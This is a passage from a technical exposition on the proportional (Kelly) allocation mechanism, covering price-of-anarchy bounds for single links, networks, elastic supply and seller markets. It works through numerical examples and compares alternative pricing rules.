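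Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2013), in *The Price of Anarchy of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism Revisited*, found the relationship, along with a shorter proof. Let the capacity be 1 and let x again be the equilibrium allocation. They fix the weights 1 − x_r at their equilibrium values and observe that x maximises the weighted sum of the (1 − x_r)U_r over all feasible allocations, because that problem has the same optimality conditions as the game. Comparing x with the social optimum y under these weights, and then adding x_r U_r(x_r) for every bidder to both sides, gives

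U(x) ≥ U(y) − the sum over bidders of x_r[U_r(y_r) − U_r(x_r)].

Only bidders who receive more at the optimum than at equilibrium can increase the sum. Such a bidder's term is x_r(U_r(y_r) − U_r(x_r)). If x_r = t y_r, then concavity and U_r(0) ≥ 0 imply that U_r(x_r) is at least t U_r(y_r), so the term is at most t(1 − t) y_r U_r(y_r). Since t(1 − t) is at most 1/4 and y_r is at most 1, the whole sum is at most U(y)/4.

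In the traffic model, the same ratio of areas limits the loss, with a road's delay function in place of the utility. The ratio is at most a quarter for any concave delay function, including a linear one. It can be close to 1 for a delay that stays low and then rises sharply, so traffic losses have no general limit. The Kelly mechanism avoids this problem because the theory assumes that utilities are concave.

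Correa and colleagues also relax that assumption. The modified problem stays concave, and the equilibrium stays unique, as long as U_r″(x)/U_r′(x) is at most 1/(1 − x), which allows some convex utilities. Their guarantees are weaker in this setting. If U_r″ never exceeds U_r′, the efficiency ratio is at least about 0.42, but for the widest class of utilities they consider, the method gives no guarantee. They leave open whether these bounds are the best possible.

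Two bidders with utility e^x − 1 belong to the class with the 0.42 guarantee. At equilibrium they split the resource evenly, for a total utility of about 1.30. Giving everything to one of them would yield about 1.72, so the ratio is about 0.76. No utility is lost when identical bidders have concave utilities. The earlier utility x² is outside even the widest class, because its marginal utility is zero at x = 0 and U″/U′ is therefore unbounded near zero.

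### What the efficiency ratio omits

The ratio counts only utilities, so it doesn't show who pays and who gains. With slopes of 1 and 1/2, price takers would pay the manager the full value of 1 and have payoffs of zero. At the Nash equilibrium, the manager collects 1/3, bidder 1 has a payoff of 4/9, and bidder 2 has 1/18. The bidders together gain 1/2 and the manager loses 2/3, so total utility falls by 1/6. The drop in payments to the manager is four times the lost utility.

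A high ratio does not imply high revenue either. In Johari's earlier case with utilities x and εx, the manager collects almost no revenue even though the bidders lose almost no utility. Caragiannis and colleagues compare revenue with the payments collected by the VCG mechanism, which is a fairer standard when one bidder has no serious rival. The Kelly mechanism collects at least half as much as VCG for two bidders with any concave utilities, and at least a fraction 1 − 1/n of the VCG revenue for n identical bidders.

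The 3/4 guarantee also assumes that the manager offers the whole capacity. Johari asks whether a manager who wants revenue would do so when the bidders are price anticipators. With linear utilities the manager would, because equilibrium bids are proportional to the advertised capacity, so withholding a tenth of it loses a tenth of the revenue. The utility loss therefore stays within 25% even when the manager seeks revenue.

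The guarantee can fail when utilities are nonlinear. Suppose two bidders each have utility x/(x + 0.1), which is concave and zero at zero, and the true capacity is 1. If the manager offers all of it, revenue is about 0.14 and total utility is 1.67, the maximum. If the manager offers only 0.2, revenue rises to its maximum of 0.25, but total utility falls to 1, a ratio of 0.6 to the maximum. Johari leaves the manager's best strategy for nonlinear utilities as an open question.

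## Networks of several links: a bid for each link or one bid for the whole route

The guarantee of 3/4 covers a single resource. In a network, a bidder needs capacity on every link of its route. Bidders can bid separately at each link, or they can make one payment for the whole route, as in Kelly's original design, and the manager then computes the link prices. Price takers reach the social optimum under both rules. Price anticipators lose at most a quarter of the optimal total utility when they bid link by link, but with one bid per route they may have no equilibrium, or one that loses nearly all of it.

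### A separate bid for each link

In the network game of Johari and Tsitsiklis, bidder r offers an amount w_jr at each link j. The manager treats every link as a market of its own. The price p_j is the sum of the bids at link j divided by its capacity C_j, and bidder r receives x_jr = w_jr/p_j there. A bidder with one route can send data only as fast as its smallest share along the route allows, so its payoff is

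U_r(the smallest x_jr on its route) − (the sum of its bids).

The game also allows a bidder several routes, in which case it sends the largest total flow that its shares permit.

No bidder gains by paying for more of one link than it can use on the others. At an equilibrium, bidder r therefore holds the same amount x_r on every link of its route that collects money. If the other bids at link j add up to W_jr, holding x_r there costs W_jr x_r/(C_j − x_r). The slope of this cost is p_j/(1 − x_r/C_j), which is the marginal cost from the one-link game. A bidder with a positive rate adds up these marginal costs along its route:

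U_r′(x_r) = the sum over its links of p_j/(1 − x_r/C_j).

Consider again the two links of capacity 1 with one long route, two short ones, and utility ln x for all three bidders. Both links have the same price p by symmetry. If the long route's rate is x_0, each short route gets 1 − x_0, and the conditions are

1/x_0 = 2p/(1 − x_0) and 1/(1 − x_0) = p/x_0.

They give p = 1/√2, or about 0.707, and x_0 = √2 − 1, or about 0.414, compared with 3/2 and 1/3 at the social optimum. The bidder on the long route gets too much because it buys the smaller share of each link and so holds back less than its rivals do. Total utility is −1.95, slightly below the optimum of −1.91.

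### Why a link with spare capacity rules out an equilibrium

Suppose the two bidders in the running example again share a route over links of capacity 1 and 2, where the capacity-2 link has a multiplier of zero.

Johari and Tsitsiklis show that no set of bids is an equilibrium on such a route, however many bidders share it.

- If nobody bids on either link, any bidder can offer a tiny amount on both and take the whole route.
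- If only one link collects money, every rate is still zero, because the other link yields nothing to anybody. Whoever is paying does better to stop, or to add a tiny bid on the other link.
- If both links collect money, the manager hands out 1 unit of the smaller link and 2 units of the larger one. Some bidder therefore holds more of the larger link than of the smaller, and it can cut its bid on the larger link without lowering its rate.

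Suppose the bids on the smaller link are 4/3 and 2/3, as in the one-link equilibrium, so that the bidders need 2/3 and 1/3 of a unit on the larger link. If they bid 0.2 and 0.1 there, they receive 4/3 and 2/3 units, twice what they can use. Bidder 1 can get the 2/3 it needs by bidding 0.05. Bidder 2 can then get its 1/3 by bidding 0.01, after which bidder 1 needs to bid only 0.005 and bidder 2 only 0.001. Each further round cuts both bids to a tenth of their previous values. The bids approach zero, but zero bids are not an equilibrium, because the proportional rule gives nobody anything when all bids are zero. A lone bidder on a single link has no best bid for the same reason.

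### Requests on links that collect no money

Johari and Tsitsiklis fix the game by letting each bidder submit a request for capacity along with its bid at every link. If anyone bids a positive amount at a link, the manager ignores the requests there and divides the capacity in proportion to the bids. If all the bids are zero, the manager grants the requests if they fit within the link's capacity and otherwise gives nobody anything on that link. Any other fixed split would work equally well when the requests exceed the capacity.

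In the example, both bidders now bid zero on the larger link and request 2/3 and 1/3. The manager grants the requests, and neither bidder can do better. The larger link's price is zero, equal to its multiplier. With a lone bidder, the extended game also has an equilibrium, in which the bidder bids zero and requests the whole resource.

A bidder cannot use a request to shut out another bidder. If bidder 1 requested all of the larger link, bidder 2 could bid a tiny amount there and receive the whole link as the only one paying. At an equilibrium, each bidder can therefore treat a link on which nobody else bids as free.

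An equilibrium of the original game becomes an equilibrium of the extended game if each bidder requests exactly the amounts it already receives. Conversely, an equilibrium of the extended game in which every link collects money is an equilibrium of the original game, because the requests then have no effect.

The extended game always has an equilibrium if utilities are concave, continuous and never decreasing. The proof begins by placing a fictitious bid of ε > 0 on every link, which removes the jump at zero and makes payoffs continuous. Each bidder's payoff is then concave in its own bids. The bids stay within fixed limits because no bidder would pay more than the whole network is worth to it. A 1965 theorem by J. B. Rosen guarantees an equilibrium in games of this kind.

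The second half of the proof lets ε shrink to zero. The equilibrium bids and amounts stay bounded, so they converge along some sequence of shrinking values of ε. The limiting bids, with the limiting amounts as requests, form an equilibrium of the extended game. If a bidder could gain by deviating from them, it could also gain by a similar deviation when ε is small but positive, which contradicts the fact that the bids there are an equilibrium. On the route with capacities 1 and 2, the real bids on the larger link add up to about ε, so they shrink to zero with it, while the bidders' amounts stay close to 2/3 and 1/3.

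### Why at least three quarters of total utility survives

If, in addition, no bidder has negative utility from receiving nothing, every equilibrium of the extended game achieves at least 3/4 of the maximum total utility. This bound holds for every network and every choice of routes.

Johari and Tsitsiklis prove it by replacing each bidder with a set of virtual bidders, one at each link, who have linear utilities. Bidder r's virtual bidder at link j has the slope

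a_jr = p_j/(1 − x_jr/C_j),

which is bidder r's marginal cost of capacity at that link. With these slopes, the bids at link j are also the Nash equilibrium of a one-link game among the virtual bidders. The one-link theorem then applies: their total utility at link j is at least 3/4 of the highest slope times C_j.

In the network with one long route and two short ones, the long-route bidder has a marginal utility of about 2.41 at equilibrium. Half of that applies to each link, so on each one it competes as a bidder with slope of about 1.21 against a rival with slope of about 1.71.

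The rest of the proof follows the tangent argument for one link, with a plane in place of the tangent line because a bidder's utility now depends on several amounts. The smallest of several amounts has a kink where those amounts are equal, and a bidder with one route holds equal amounts at equilibrium, so many planes touch the utility from above at that point. The proof uses the plane whose slopes are the marginal costs a_jr.

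A single link is itself a network, so the constant 3/4 cannot be higher. No network does worse than the worst case for a single link. Johari and Tsitsiklis extend the theorem beyond links and routes to bidders whose utility is any concave, nondecreasing function of the amounts of several resources, such as firms that buy different raw materials.

*On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources* (Christodoulou, Sgouritsa and Tang, 2015) reports a larger loss in what it calls the polyhedral environment, where linear inequalities limit the allocation. The price of anarchy is exactly 2 for equilibria in which bidders do not randomize, so the efficiency ratio is 1/2. This is consistent with the 3/4 theorem, which would cover such limits if utilities were concave and bidders bid separately for each limit. The lower ratio therefore has to come from relaxing one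 of those two conditions.

### When the equilibrium is unique

Johari and Tsitsiklis establish uniqueness in one special case, in which all links have the same capacity C and each bidder has one fixed route. The factor 1 − x_r/C is then the same on every link of the route, and the first-order condition becomes

U_r′(x_r)(1 − x_r/C) = the sum of the prices on the route.

This is the optimality condition of a welfare problem with modified utilities, as in the single-link case, but with a capacity constraint for every link. If the utilities are strictly increasing, the problem has only one solution.

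The rates are unique, but the bids need not be. If two links in series both have capacity 1, the bidders in the running example can pay 4/3 and 2/3 on one link and nothing on the other, or half of those amounts on each link. Their rates are 2/3 and 1/3 either way.

When capacities differ, the factors 1 − x_r/C_j differ along a route and no longer combine into one modified utility for each bidder. Johari and Tsitsiklis left uniqueness in general networks as an open question in 2004. The later paper by Christodoulou and colleagues also lets bidders bid for each resource, but it concerns the size of the loss, not uniqueness. The 3/4 theorem holds at every equilibrium, so it does not need uniqueness.

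### One bid for the whole route

Yang and Hajek study price anticipators under Kelly's original rule in a network where one long route crosses L links and each link also has a bidder of its own. If the long route's rate is x_0, the single-link bidder on link l receives C_l − x_0, and the manager chooses x_0 to maximise

w_0 ln x_0 + w_1 ln(C_1 − x_0) + … + w_L ln(C_L − x_0).

They make one change to Kelly's rule. A single-link bidder who offers nothing still receives any capacity that the long route leaves unused, and the price of its link is then zero.

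Yang and Hajek's first example has two links, with capacities 5 and 8. The long-route bidder has utility x, the bidder on the smaller link has utility x/8, and the bidder on the larger link has utility x. Yang and Hajek show that any equilibrium must satisfy the first-order conditions, and that only one set of bids satisfies them. The long-route bidder bids 2, the bidder on the smaller link bids 0, and the bidder on the larger link bids 2. They receive rates of 4, 1 and 4, respectively.

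These bids are not an equilibrium. The bidder on the larger link has a payoff of 4 − 2 = 2. If it bids zero instead, the long route's rate rises only to 5, because the smaller link can carry no more. The bidder then receives 3 units for free, so its payoff is 3. With the original bid, it paid 2 for one extra unit that is worth 1 to it.

The first-order conditions miss this because the payoff is not concave in the bid. While the bidder on the larger link offers less than 1.2, the long route still fills the smaller link, so the bid buys nothing and the payoff falls from 3 to 1.8. Above 1.2, the bid starts to displace the long route, and the payoff rises again to a second peak of 2 at a bid of 2. Bidding zero does not lead to an equilibrium either, because the long-route bidder would then be the only one paying and would cut its bid towards zero. The bidder on the larger link could then profit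 by bidding again.

This network does have an equilibrium when users are price takers, with bids of 0, 5/8 and 8 and the maximum total utility of 8.625. Price anticipators also have one if they bid separately at each link. Their first-order conditions give rates of about 3.39 on the long route, 1.61 on the smaller link and 4.61 on the larger one. Total utility is then about 8.20, for an efficiency ratio of 0.95.

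### An equilibrium that loses almost everything

Yang and Hajek's second example has an equilibrium, but an inefficient one. There are L links of capacity 1. Each single-link bidder has utility x, and the long-route bidder has utility γx, where γ is less than L. One unit on the long route is worth γ and displaces L units worth 1 each, so the social optimum gives the long route nothing and achieves a total utility of L.

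Let W be the sum of the single-link bids. The surrogate problem gives the long route w_0/(w_0 + W) and every single-link bidder W/(w_0 + W). The first-order conditions are

γW/(w_0 + W)² = 1 for the long-route bidder;

w_0/(w_0 + W)² = 1 for each single-link bidder that offers a positive amount.

They give w_0 = γW and W = γ/(γ + 1)². The long route's rate is γ/(γ + 1), and every single-link bidder receives 1/(γ + 1). Only the sum W matters, so the single-link bidders can divide it among themselves in any way, and the rates stay the same. The efficiency ratio is

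(γ² + L)/(L(γ + 1)).

With γ = 9 and L = 81, the long route takes 0.9 of every link. The long route contributes 8.1 to total utility, and the 81 single-link bidders together contribute another 8.1. The total is 16.2 out of a possible 81, a ratio of 0.2. When L = γ², as here, the ratio equals 2/(γ + 1), which approaches zero as γ grows. If γ is fixed, the ratio approaches 1/(γ + 1) as L grows.

The loss arises because a single-link bidder that raises its bid pays the whole increase but gets only part of the benefit. Its higher bid lowers the long route's rate on all 81 links, so the other 80 single-link bidders gain capacity without paying more. At the equilibrium with γ = 9, an extra 0.01 from one single-link bidder would cut the long route's rate by about 0.01. That bidder would gain about 0.01 of capacity, just enough to cover its payment. Total utility would rise by about 0.72, because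 the 81 single-link bidders would gain 0.01 each and the long-route bidder would lose 0.09. Economists call this a public-good problem.

Separate bids remove the problem, because a bid at one link competes only with the long-route bidder's offer at that link. The first-order conditions of the per-link game then give the long route a rate of γ/(γ + L). When γ = 9 and L = 81, this rate is 0.1 and the efficiency ratio is about 0.91. The long-route bidder spends 0.81 in both games. The 81 single-link bidders bid 0.09 in total when there is one bid per route, but with separate bids each of them bids 0.09 on its own link, where the long-route bidder bids only 0.01.

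The following table lists, for several numbers of links L, the value γ = √(L + 1) − 1 at which the one-bid ratio is lowest, and compares the two games at that value.

| Links L | Long route's slope γ | Efficiency ratio, one bid per route | Efficiency ratio, a bid per link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.414 | 0.828 | 0.828 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.850 |
| 24 | 4 | 0.333 | 0.881 |
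| 80 | 8 | 0.200 | 0.918 |

With one link the two games are identical. With two links, the one-bid ratio can fall to about 0.73, which is below 3/4. In this family of networks, the per-link ratio never falls below 0.828. It equals the ratio for two bidders on one link with linear utilities of slopes L and γ, as if the single-link bidders acted as one.

The same effect appears, more mildly, in the two-link network where all three bidders have utility ln x.

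| | Social optimum (price takers) | A bid per link | One bid per route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate on the long route | 0.333 | 0.414 | 0.500 |
| Rate on each short route | 0.667 | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Total payments | 3.00 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Total utility | −1.91 | −1.95 | −2.08 |

### How the two games are related

Johari shows that the manager divides the capacity the same way in both games, which differ only in what the bidders foresee. If each bidder adds up its payments along its route in an equilibrium of the per-link game and submits the total as a single bid under Kelly's rule, every bidder that pays something receives the same rate as before. With γ = 9 and L = 81, the totals are 0.81 for the long route and 0.09 for each single-link bidder, and the surrogate problem again gives the long route 0.1.

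These totals are not an equilibrium of the one-bid game, because the manager decides how to spread the long-route bidder's 0.81 over the links. In the per-link game, a single-link bidder that cut its bid from 0.09 to zero would lose its whole share, because the long-route bidder would still be bidding 0.01 on that link. In the one-bid game, the manager would move that 0.01 to the other 80 links, and the single-link bidder would lose only about 0.001 of capacity.

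Johari therefore calls an equilibrium of the per-link game a "limited response equilibrium" of the one-bid game. Each bidder foresees how its total payment changes the link prices, but not how the manager will move the other bidders' money between links. If bidders who make one payment per route reason only that far, they still achieve at least 3/4 of the maximum total utility. To reason further, a bidder would need to know the other bidders' routes and payments. An ordinary user of a large network is unlikely to know these, but a few large companies that buy capacity from the same network might.

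Separate bids also require more communication. With 81 links, the long-route bidder must send 81 bids and 81 requests instead of one number, and must track the price of every link. Yang and Hajek keep the single bid but change what bidders pay, using a mechanism that combines Kelly's surrogate utilities with VCG payments.

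## When the amount supplied can change with the price

So far the manager has had a fixed capacity that is free to use up to its limit and impossible to exceed. Many resources are more flexible. For example, a network can carry more traffic if its users accept longer delays or its owner pays for more equipment. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan's 1998 paper also covers this case by replacing the capacity limit with a cost that rises with total use.

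### Marginal cost in place of the capacity multiplier

Let q be the total amount supplied and K(q) the cost of supplying it, in money. The marginal cost m(q) is the slope of K, or the cost of one more small unit. The manager's problem becomes

maximise U_1(x_1) + … + U_R(x_R) − K(q)

subject to x_1 + … + x_R = q, and every x_r ≥ 0.

Economists call this objective the aggregate surplus. Like total utility, it leaves out payments.

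The constraint now says that the manager supplies exactly what it hands out, and it has a multiplier μ. The Lagrangian is

U_1(x_1) + … + U_R(x_R) − K(q) − μ(x_1 + … + x_R − q).

The Lagrangian's slope in q is μ − m(q), which is zero at any optimum with positive supply, so μ = m(q). The other conditions are unchanged: U_r′(x_r) = m(q) for every bidder who receives a positive amount, and U_r′(0) ≤ m(q) for every bidder who receives nothing. The multiplier is still the value of one more unit to the bidders, and it now also equals the cost of producing that unit.

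To set a price, the manager adds up the bids to get W and looks for a total q and a price p that satisfy W = pq and p = m(q). Together these give

q m(q) = W.

If marginal cost is zero at q = 0, strictly increasing, and convex, this equation has exactly one solution for any W. Each bidder then receives w_r/p.

Suppose the running example's bidders, with utilities 4 ln x and ln x, face a marginal cost of 5q instead of a capacity of 1. Price takers bid 4 and 1 at any price, so the manager's revenue, 5q · q, must equal 5. The manager therefore supplies 1 unit at a price of 5, and the bidders receive 0.8 and 0.2. This is the social optimum, because 4/0.8 and 1/0.2 both equal the marginal cost of 5. In general, price takers' conditions match those of the surplus problem, with m(q) in place of the multiplier, so price takers always reach the optimum. The manager collects 5 and spends K(1) = 2.5.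 It never loses money under this rule, because every unit sells at the cost of the last and most expensive one.

### Price anticipators buy too little

How far a bid moves the price now depends on the elasticity of marginal cost,

e = q m′(q)/m(q),

which is the percentage by which marginal cost rises when total supply rises by 1%. If total bids rise by 1%, part of the money brings out new supply, and the price rises by only e/(1 + e) percent. With a fixed capacity it would rise by the full 1%. If marginal cost is differentiable, a price anticipator with a positive amount therefore bids so that

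U_r′(x_r) × (1 − (e/(1 + e)) × x_r/q) = p.

When marginal cost is proportional to q, e = 1 and the factor is 1 − x_r/(2q). As e grows without limit, the factor approaches its value for a fixed capacity.

With elastic supply, a lone bidder has a best bid, because a tiny bid buys only a tiny amount rather than the whole resource. If the bidder's utility from x units is 3x and the marginal cost of supplying q units is q, its best bid satisfies 3 × 1/2 = q, so it pays 2.25 for 1.5 units. For the same reason, when bidders bid separately at each link, a network with elastic links always has an equilibrium. With fixed links, bidders must also be able to request free capacity to guarantee one.

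In 2005, Johari, Tsitsiklis and Shie Mannor proved that an equilibrium always exists on a single link too. It is unique if marginal cost is differentiable and its elasticity never falls as q grows, which is true when marginal cost is any power of q.

The total q supplied at a Nash equilibrium is always below the optimal total. Every active bidder's marginal utility exceeds the price m(q). If q were at least the optimal total, each of these marginal utilities would exceed the optimal marginal cost, so each active bidder would receive more at the optimum than at equilibrium. The optimal total would then exceed q, which is a contradiction. Price anticipators therefore lose surplus in two ways, by dividing the supply inefficiently and by inducing too little of it.

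### The bound of 4√2 − 5

Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis found that the surplus at any Nash equilibrium is at least 4√2 − 5, or about 0.657, of the maximum. The theorem requires concave utilities that are not negative at zero, and a convex, strictly increasing marginal cost that starts at zero. The loss is thus at most about 34%, compared with 25% when capacity is fixed.

The proof begins with the same tangent argument as for fixed capacity, which shows that linear utilities are the worst case. We choose units so that the equilibrium total and the highest slope both equal 1, and write a = m(1) for the equilibrium price. The surplus is then lowest when the bidder with slope 1 competes against very many tiny bidders whose slopes are just above a.

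The last step is to find the worst marginal cost curve through the point (1, a). Replacing the curve to the left of 1 with a straight line from the origin raises the cost of the first unit. This lowers the equilibrium surplus and the optimal surplus by the same amount, so their ratio falls. Replacing the curve to the right of 1 with its tangent at 1 makes further supply cheaper, which raises only the optimal surplus, so the ratio falls again. The worst curve therefore has two straight pieces, and the ratio depends only on a and the slope of the right-hand piece. It is lowest when a = 2 − √2, or about 0.586, and that slope grows without limit.

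In this limit, the manager can supply 1 unit at a total cost of 0.293 and cannot supply any more. At equilibrium, the bidder with slope 1 gets 0.414 of that unit, and the tiny bidders get the rest.

| | Social optimum | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Total utility | 1.000 | 0.757 |
| Cost | 0.293 | 0.293 |
| Surplus | 0.707 | 0.464 |

The utility lost is 0.243, slightly less than the 0.25 lost in the worst case for a free, fixed capacity. It is a higher percentage of the surplus because the cost makes the surplus smaller.

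Less extreme cost curves give worst-case losses close to 25%. If marginal cost is proportional to q, the ratio is at least 20/27, or about 0.741. If it is proportional to a higher power of q, the guarantee rises towards 3/4 as the power grows and the curve gets closer to a fixed capacity.

The requirement that marginal cost starts at zero is essential. Johari gives an example in which marginal cost is a constant a, just below 1, for the first unit and rises with slope 1 after that. Two bidders have utilities x and ax. When a = 0.9, there is an equilibrium at which they receive 0.19 and 0.81. The second bidder's units are worth exactly what they cost, so they add nothing to surplus, and the ratio of equilibrium surplus to maximum surplus is about 0.18. This ratio falls to zero as a approaches 1. The requirement fails in at least one natural model of congestion, in which the cost is proportional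 to the average length of a simple queue, because the marginal cost is positive even when the link is empty.

### Bidders who name quantities

The manager could instead ask each bidder for the amount it wants, supply the total q, and charge everyone m(q) per unit. Economists call this Cournot competition. It makes no sense for a fixed capacity, since the requests might exceed it, but elastic supply can meet any total. Price takers again reach the optimum. A price anticipator with a positive amount chooses x_r so that

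U_r′(x_r) = m(q) + x_r m′(q),

because one more unit costs the current price and also raises the price of every unit the bidder already buys.

When bidders name payments, each takes the others' payments as fixed, so a higher bid raises the price and reduces the amounts the others receive. When they name quantities, each takes the others' quantities as fixed, so any extra unit has to come from new supply. At the same price and total supply, a bidder with share s faces a marginal cost of p(1 + es) if bidders name quantities and p/(1 − es/(1 + e)) if they name payments. The marginal cost is higher when bidders name quantities, for any share strictly between 0 and 1. With e = 1 and s = 1/2, it is 1.5p instead of 1.33p.

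Suppose two bidders have utilities 3x and 2x, and the marginal cost of supplying q units in total is q. At the optimum, q = 3 and bidder 1 receives everything. If bidders name payments, the conditions are 3(1 − s/2) = q and 2(1 − (1 − s)/2) = q, where s is bidder 1's share, so s = 0.8 and q = 1.8. If they name quantities, the conditions are 3 = q + x_1 and 2 = q + x_2. Adding them gives 5 = 3q, so q = 5/3.

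| | Social optimum | Naming payments | Naming quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total supplied, and price | 3 | 1.80 | 1.67 |
| Bidder 1 receives | 3 | 1.44 | 1.33 |
| Bidder 2 receives | 0 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Surplus | 4.50 | 3.42 | 3.28 |
| Efficiency ratio | 1 | 0.760 | 0.728 |

The running example with marginal cost 5q follows the same pattern. Its optimum is (0.8, 0.2) at a price of 5. Price anticipators who name payments receive about 0.611 and 0.212 at a price of 4.11, and the surplus falls by about 0.21. If they name quantities, they receive 0.584 and 0.202 at a price of 3.93, and the surplus falls by about 0.29. With a fixed capacity of 1, the price fell to 2.

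Johari and Tsitsiklis (2006), in *A Scalable Network Resource Allocation Mechanism With Bounded Efficiency Loss*, proved that a mechanism in which bidders name quantities loses at most a third of the maximum surplus if marginal cost is affine, meaning a constant plus a multiple of q. The bound holds despite the constant because adding the same amount to the price of every unit has the same effect as lowering each bidder's marginal utility by that amount.

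The worst case again has one large bidder and many tiny ones. When the marginal cost is q, the large bidder has slope 3/2 and the tiny ones have slopes just above 1. The large bidder buys half a unit, and the others buy another half between them. The surplus is 3/4, while the optimum gives the large bidder 1.5 units and has a surplus of 9/8.

No such guarantee holds for general convex costs. Suppose the marginal cost is 0.1q up to one unit and then rises almost vertically, and the bidders have utilities x and 0.2x. If they name quantities, there is an equilibrium in which the second bidder holds nearly the whole unit. The first bidder values it five times as much but can only ask for new supply, which is prohibitively expensive. The ratio of equilibrium surplus to maximum surplus is about 0.16. If they name payments, the first bidder can outbid the second, and the ratio is about 0.86.

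Naming quantities partly makes up for this weakness in a network, because bidders can name either an amount for each link or a single rate for each route, and the equilibria give the same rates. With affine marginal costs on every link, the loss is therefore at most a third even with one rate per route, and a bidder needs to know only the total price of each route. Kelly's single payment per route can lose nearly everything when capacities are fixed, and Johari conjectures that the same is true of elastic links.

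### When sellers bid to meet a fixed demand

In electricity markets, by contrast, demand often hardly responds to price in the short run, and several generating companies compete to meet it. Let demand be a fixed amount D, and let seller n have a convex cost K_n(s_n) of producing s_n. The manager wants the sellers to produce D at the lowest total cost. If the costs are differentiable, the Lagrange multiplier on the demand constraint is the marginal cost that all active sellers share at the optimum.

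Kelly's rule fails if the manager simply reverses it, so that each seller names the revenue it wants and produces a proportional part of D. A seller could then demand ever more revenue while its cost never exceeded K_n(D). Johari's rule instead has seller n choose a number w_n ≥ 0, which commits it to the supply function

S(p, w_n) = D − w_n/p.

A seller's revenue at price p is pD − w_n, so w_n is the part of the market's total revenue pD that it gives up. With N sellers, total supply equals D when

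p = (w_1 + … + w_N)/((N − 1)D).

Sellers who take this price as given produce until their marginal cost equals it, which minimizes total cost. Price anticipators hold back to push the price up. Their condition, for a seller with a positive amount, is

K_n′(s_n) × (1 + s_n/((N − 2)D)) = p.

With two sellers, the price times D is w_1 + w_2, so seller 1's revenue is w_2 whatever it bids. It can cut its production without losing any revenue, so no equilibrium exists. With three or more sellers, an equilibrium exists and the amounts produced are unique.

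Suppose three sellers face a demand of 1, and their marginal costs are constant at 1, 1.5 and 1.5. Total cost is lowest when seller 1 produces everything, which costs 1, and the multiplier is then 1. At the Nash equilibrium, seller 1 produces 5/7 and the others produce 1/7 each, and the price is about 1.71. The total cost is 8/7, about 14% above the minimum.

Johari proves that total cost at equilibrium is at most 1 + 1/(N − 2) times the minimum. By the first-order condition above, the equilibrium minimizes the sum of modified costs, each of which lies between the true cost and 1 + 1/(N − 2) times the true cost, so its true total cost is at most that factor times the minimum. This bound is exact, whereas the corresponding argument for buyers gives a loss of a half when the true limit is a quarter. With three sellers, the cost can be up to twice the minimum, and with twelve, up to 10% higher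 than the minimum. Johari and Tsitsiklis report that the same bound holds when demand is random.

The excess cost shrinks as sellers join, even if one of them produces nearly everything. In the market for buyers, by contrast, one large bidder among many small ones can cause the full 25% loss. Even a seller that produces almost nothing commits, through its supply function, to raise its output by about D/p for each unit increase in price, so each additional seller makes it harder for the dominant one to raise the price by holding back output. However, the model assumes that any seller could produce any amount at a finite cost, and a small power station could not honour a commitment to supply most of a region's demand. Johari also notes that generators have start-up costs, which make their cost functions non-convex and put them outside the theorem.

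## Other rules that charge everyone the same price

When capacity is fixed and bidders anticipate prices, Kelly's rule guarantees 3/4 of the maximum total utility. Many other rules also take one number from each bidder and charge everyone the same price, and some of them might lose less. In 2009, Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that no rule in a broad class can guarantee more than 3/4. In 2026, Caragiannis and colleagues described a family of rules whose guarantees come as close to 1 as the manager likes. The two results are consistent because the 2026 rules don't meet one of the conditions that define the 2009 class.

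### Bids as choices of a demand curve

Johari and Tsitsiklis replace Kelly's demand curve θ/p with a general function D(p, θ), which the manager announces in advance. Each bidder r picks a number θ_r ≥ 0, and the manager finds the price p at which the demands D(p, θ_r) add up to the capacity C. Bidder r then receives D(p, θ_r) and pays p for each unit.

One alternative to Kelly's rule is D(p, θ) = θ/√p. If the bids add up to W, total demand is W/√p, which equals the capacity C when the price is (W/C)². With a capacity of 1, bidders who bid 3 and 1 still get three quarters and one quarter of the resource, but the price is 16 instead of 4 under Kelly's rule.

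The 2009 class contains every function D that meets three conditions:

1. D is differentiable, and for any capacity and any bids that are not all zero, exactly one price makes total demand equal to capacity.
2. A price anticipator's payoff is a concave function of its own bid, for any concave utility and any bids by the others.
3. At any price, a bidder can obtain any amount by choosing a suitable bid.

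Under the concavity condition, any bid that satisfies the first-order condition is a best bid, which makes Nash equilibria easy to find. The condition that every amount is available lets a price taker ask for exactly the amount it wants.

For every rule in the class, Johari and Tsitsiklis prove that a competitive equilibrium exists and is a social optimum, and that price anticipators have exactly one Nash equilibrium. They also prove that D must have the form θ/B(p), where B is a concave and strictly increasing function of the price. Every rule in the class therefore divides the resource in proportion to the bids, and the rules differ only in the price that goes with a given total of bids. Finally, the worst-case efficiency ratio is at most 3/4, and only Kelly's rule attains it. (Measuring bids in different units, as in D = 2θ/p, does not count as a different rule.)

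### How the proof works

The proof first shows that the allocation must be proportional. A bidder with utility ax has a payoff of a times the amount it receives, minus its payment. When a is very large, the payoff is almost entirely the first term, so the amount must be concave in the bid. When a is tiny, the payoff is almost entirely the second term, so the payment must be convex in the bid.

As the number of bidders and the capacity grow together, one bidder's effect on the price vanishes. In the limit, the bidder is a price taker, and its payoff (a − p)D(p, θ) must still be concave in θ. This requires D to be concave in θ when a > p and convex when a < p, so D must be a straight line in θ. The line starts at zero, because otherwise a bidder could not ask for a very small amount. Therefore, D(p, θ) = θ/B(p).

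The amounts add up to C when B(p) = W/C, so the price depends only on the total bid W and equals p = Φ(W/C), where Φ is the inverse of B. A lone bidder that bids θ pays CΦ(θ/C), and since payments are convex in the bid, Φ is convex. A convex function that starts from zero grows at least in proportion to its input, so a 1% rise in total bids raises the price by at least 1%. Let ψ be the elasticity of the price with respect to total bids. It is 1 for Kelly's rule and 2 for D = θ/√p.

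A price anticipator with a positive amount then chooses its bid so that

U_r′(x_r) = p(1 + ψ x_r/(C − x_r)).

The right side is the bidder's marginal cost. A bidder with half of the resource has a marginal cost of 2p under Kelly's rule and 3p when ψ = 2, so it reduces its demand more under the second rule.

The last step is an example that does worse than 3/4 whenever ψ is above 1. Let the capacity be 1, and let a bidder with slope 1 compete against very many tiny bidders with slopes just above 1/2, so that the price is 1/2. The large bidder's condition gives it a share of 1/(1 + ψ), and total utility is

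1/2 + 1/(2(1 + ψ)).

This is 3/4 when ψ = 1 and 2/3 when ψ = 2. The maximum is 1.

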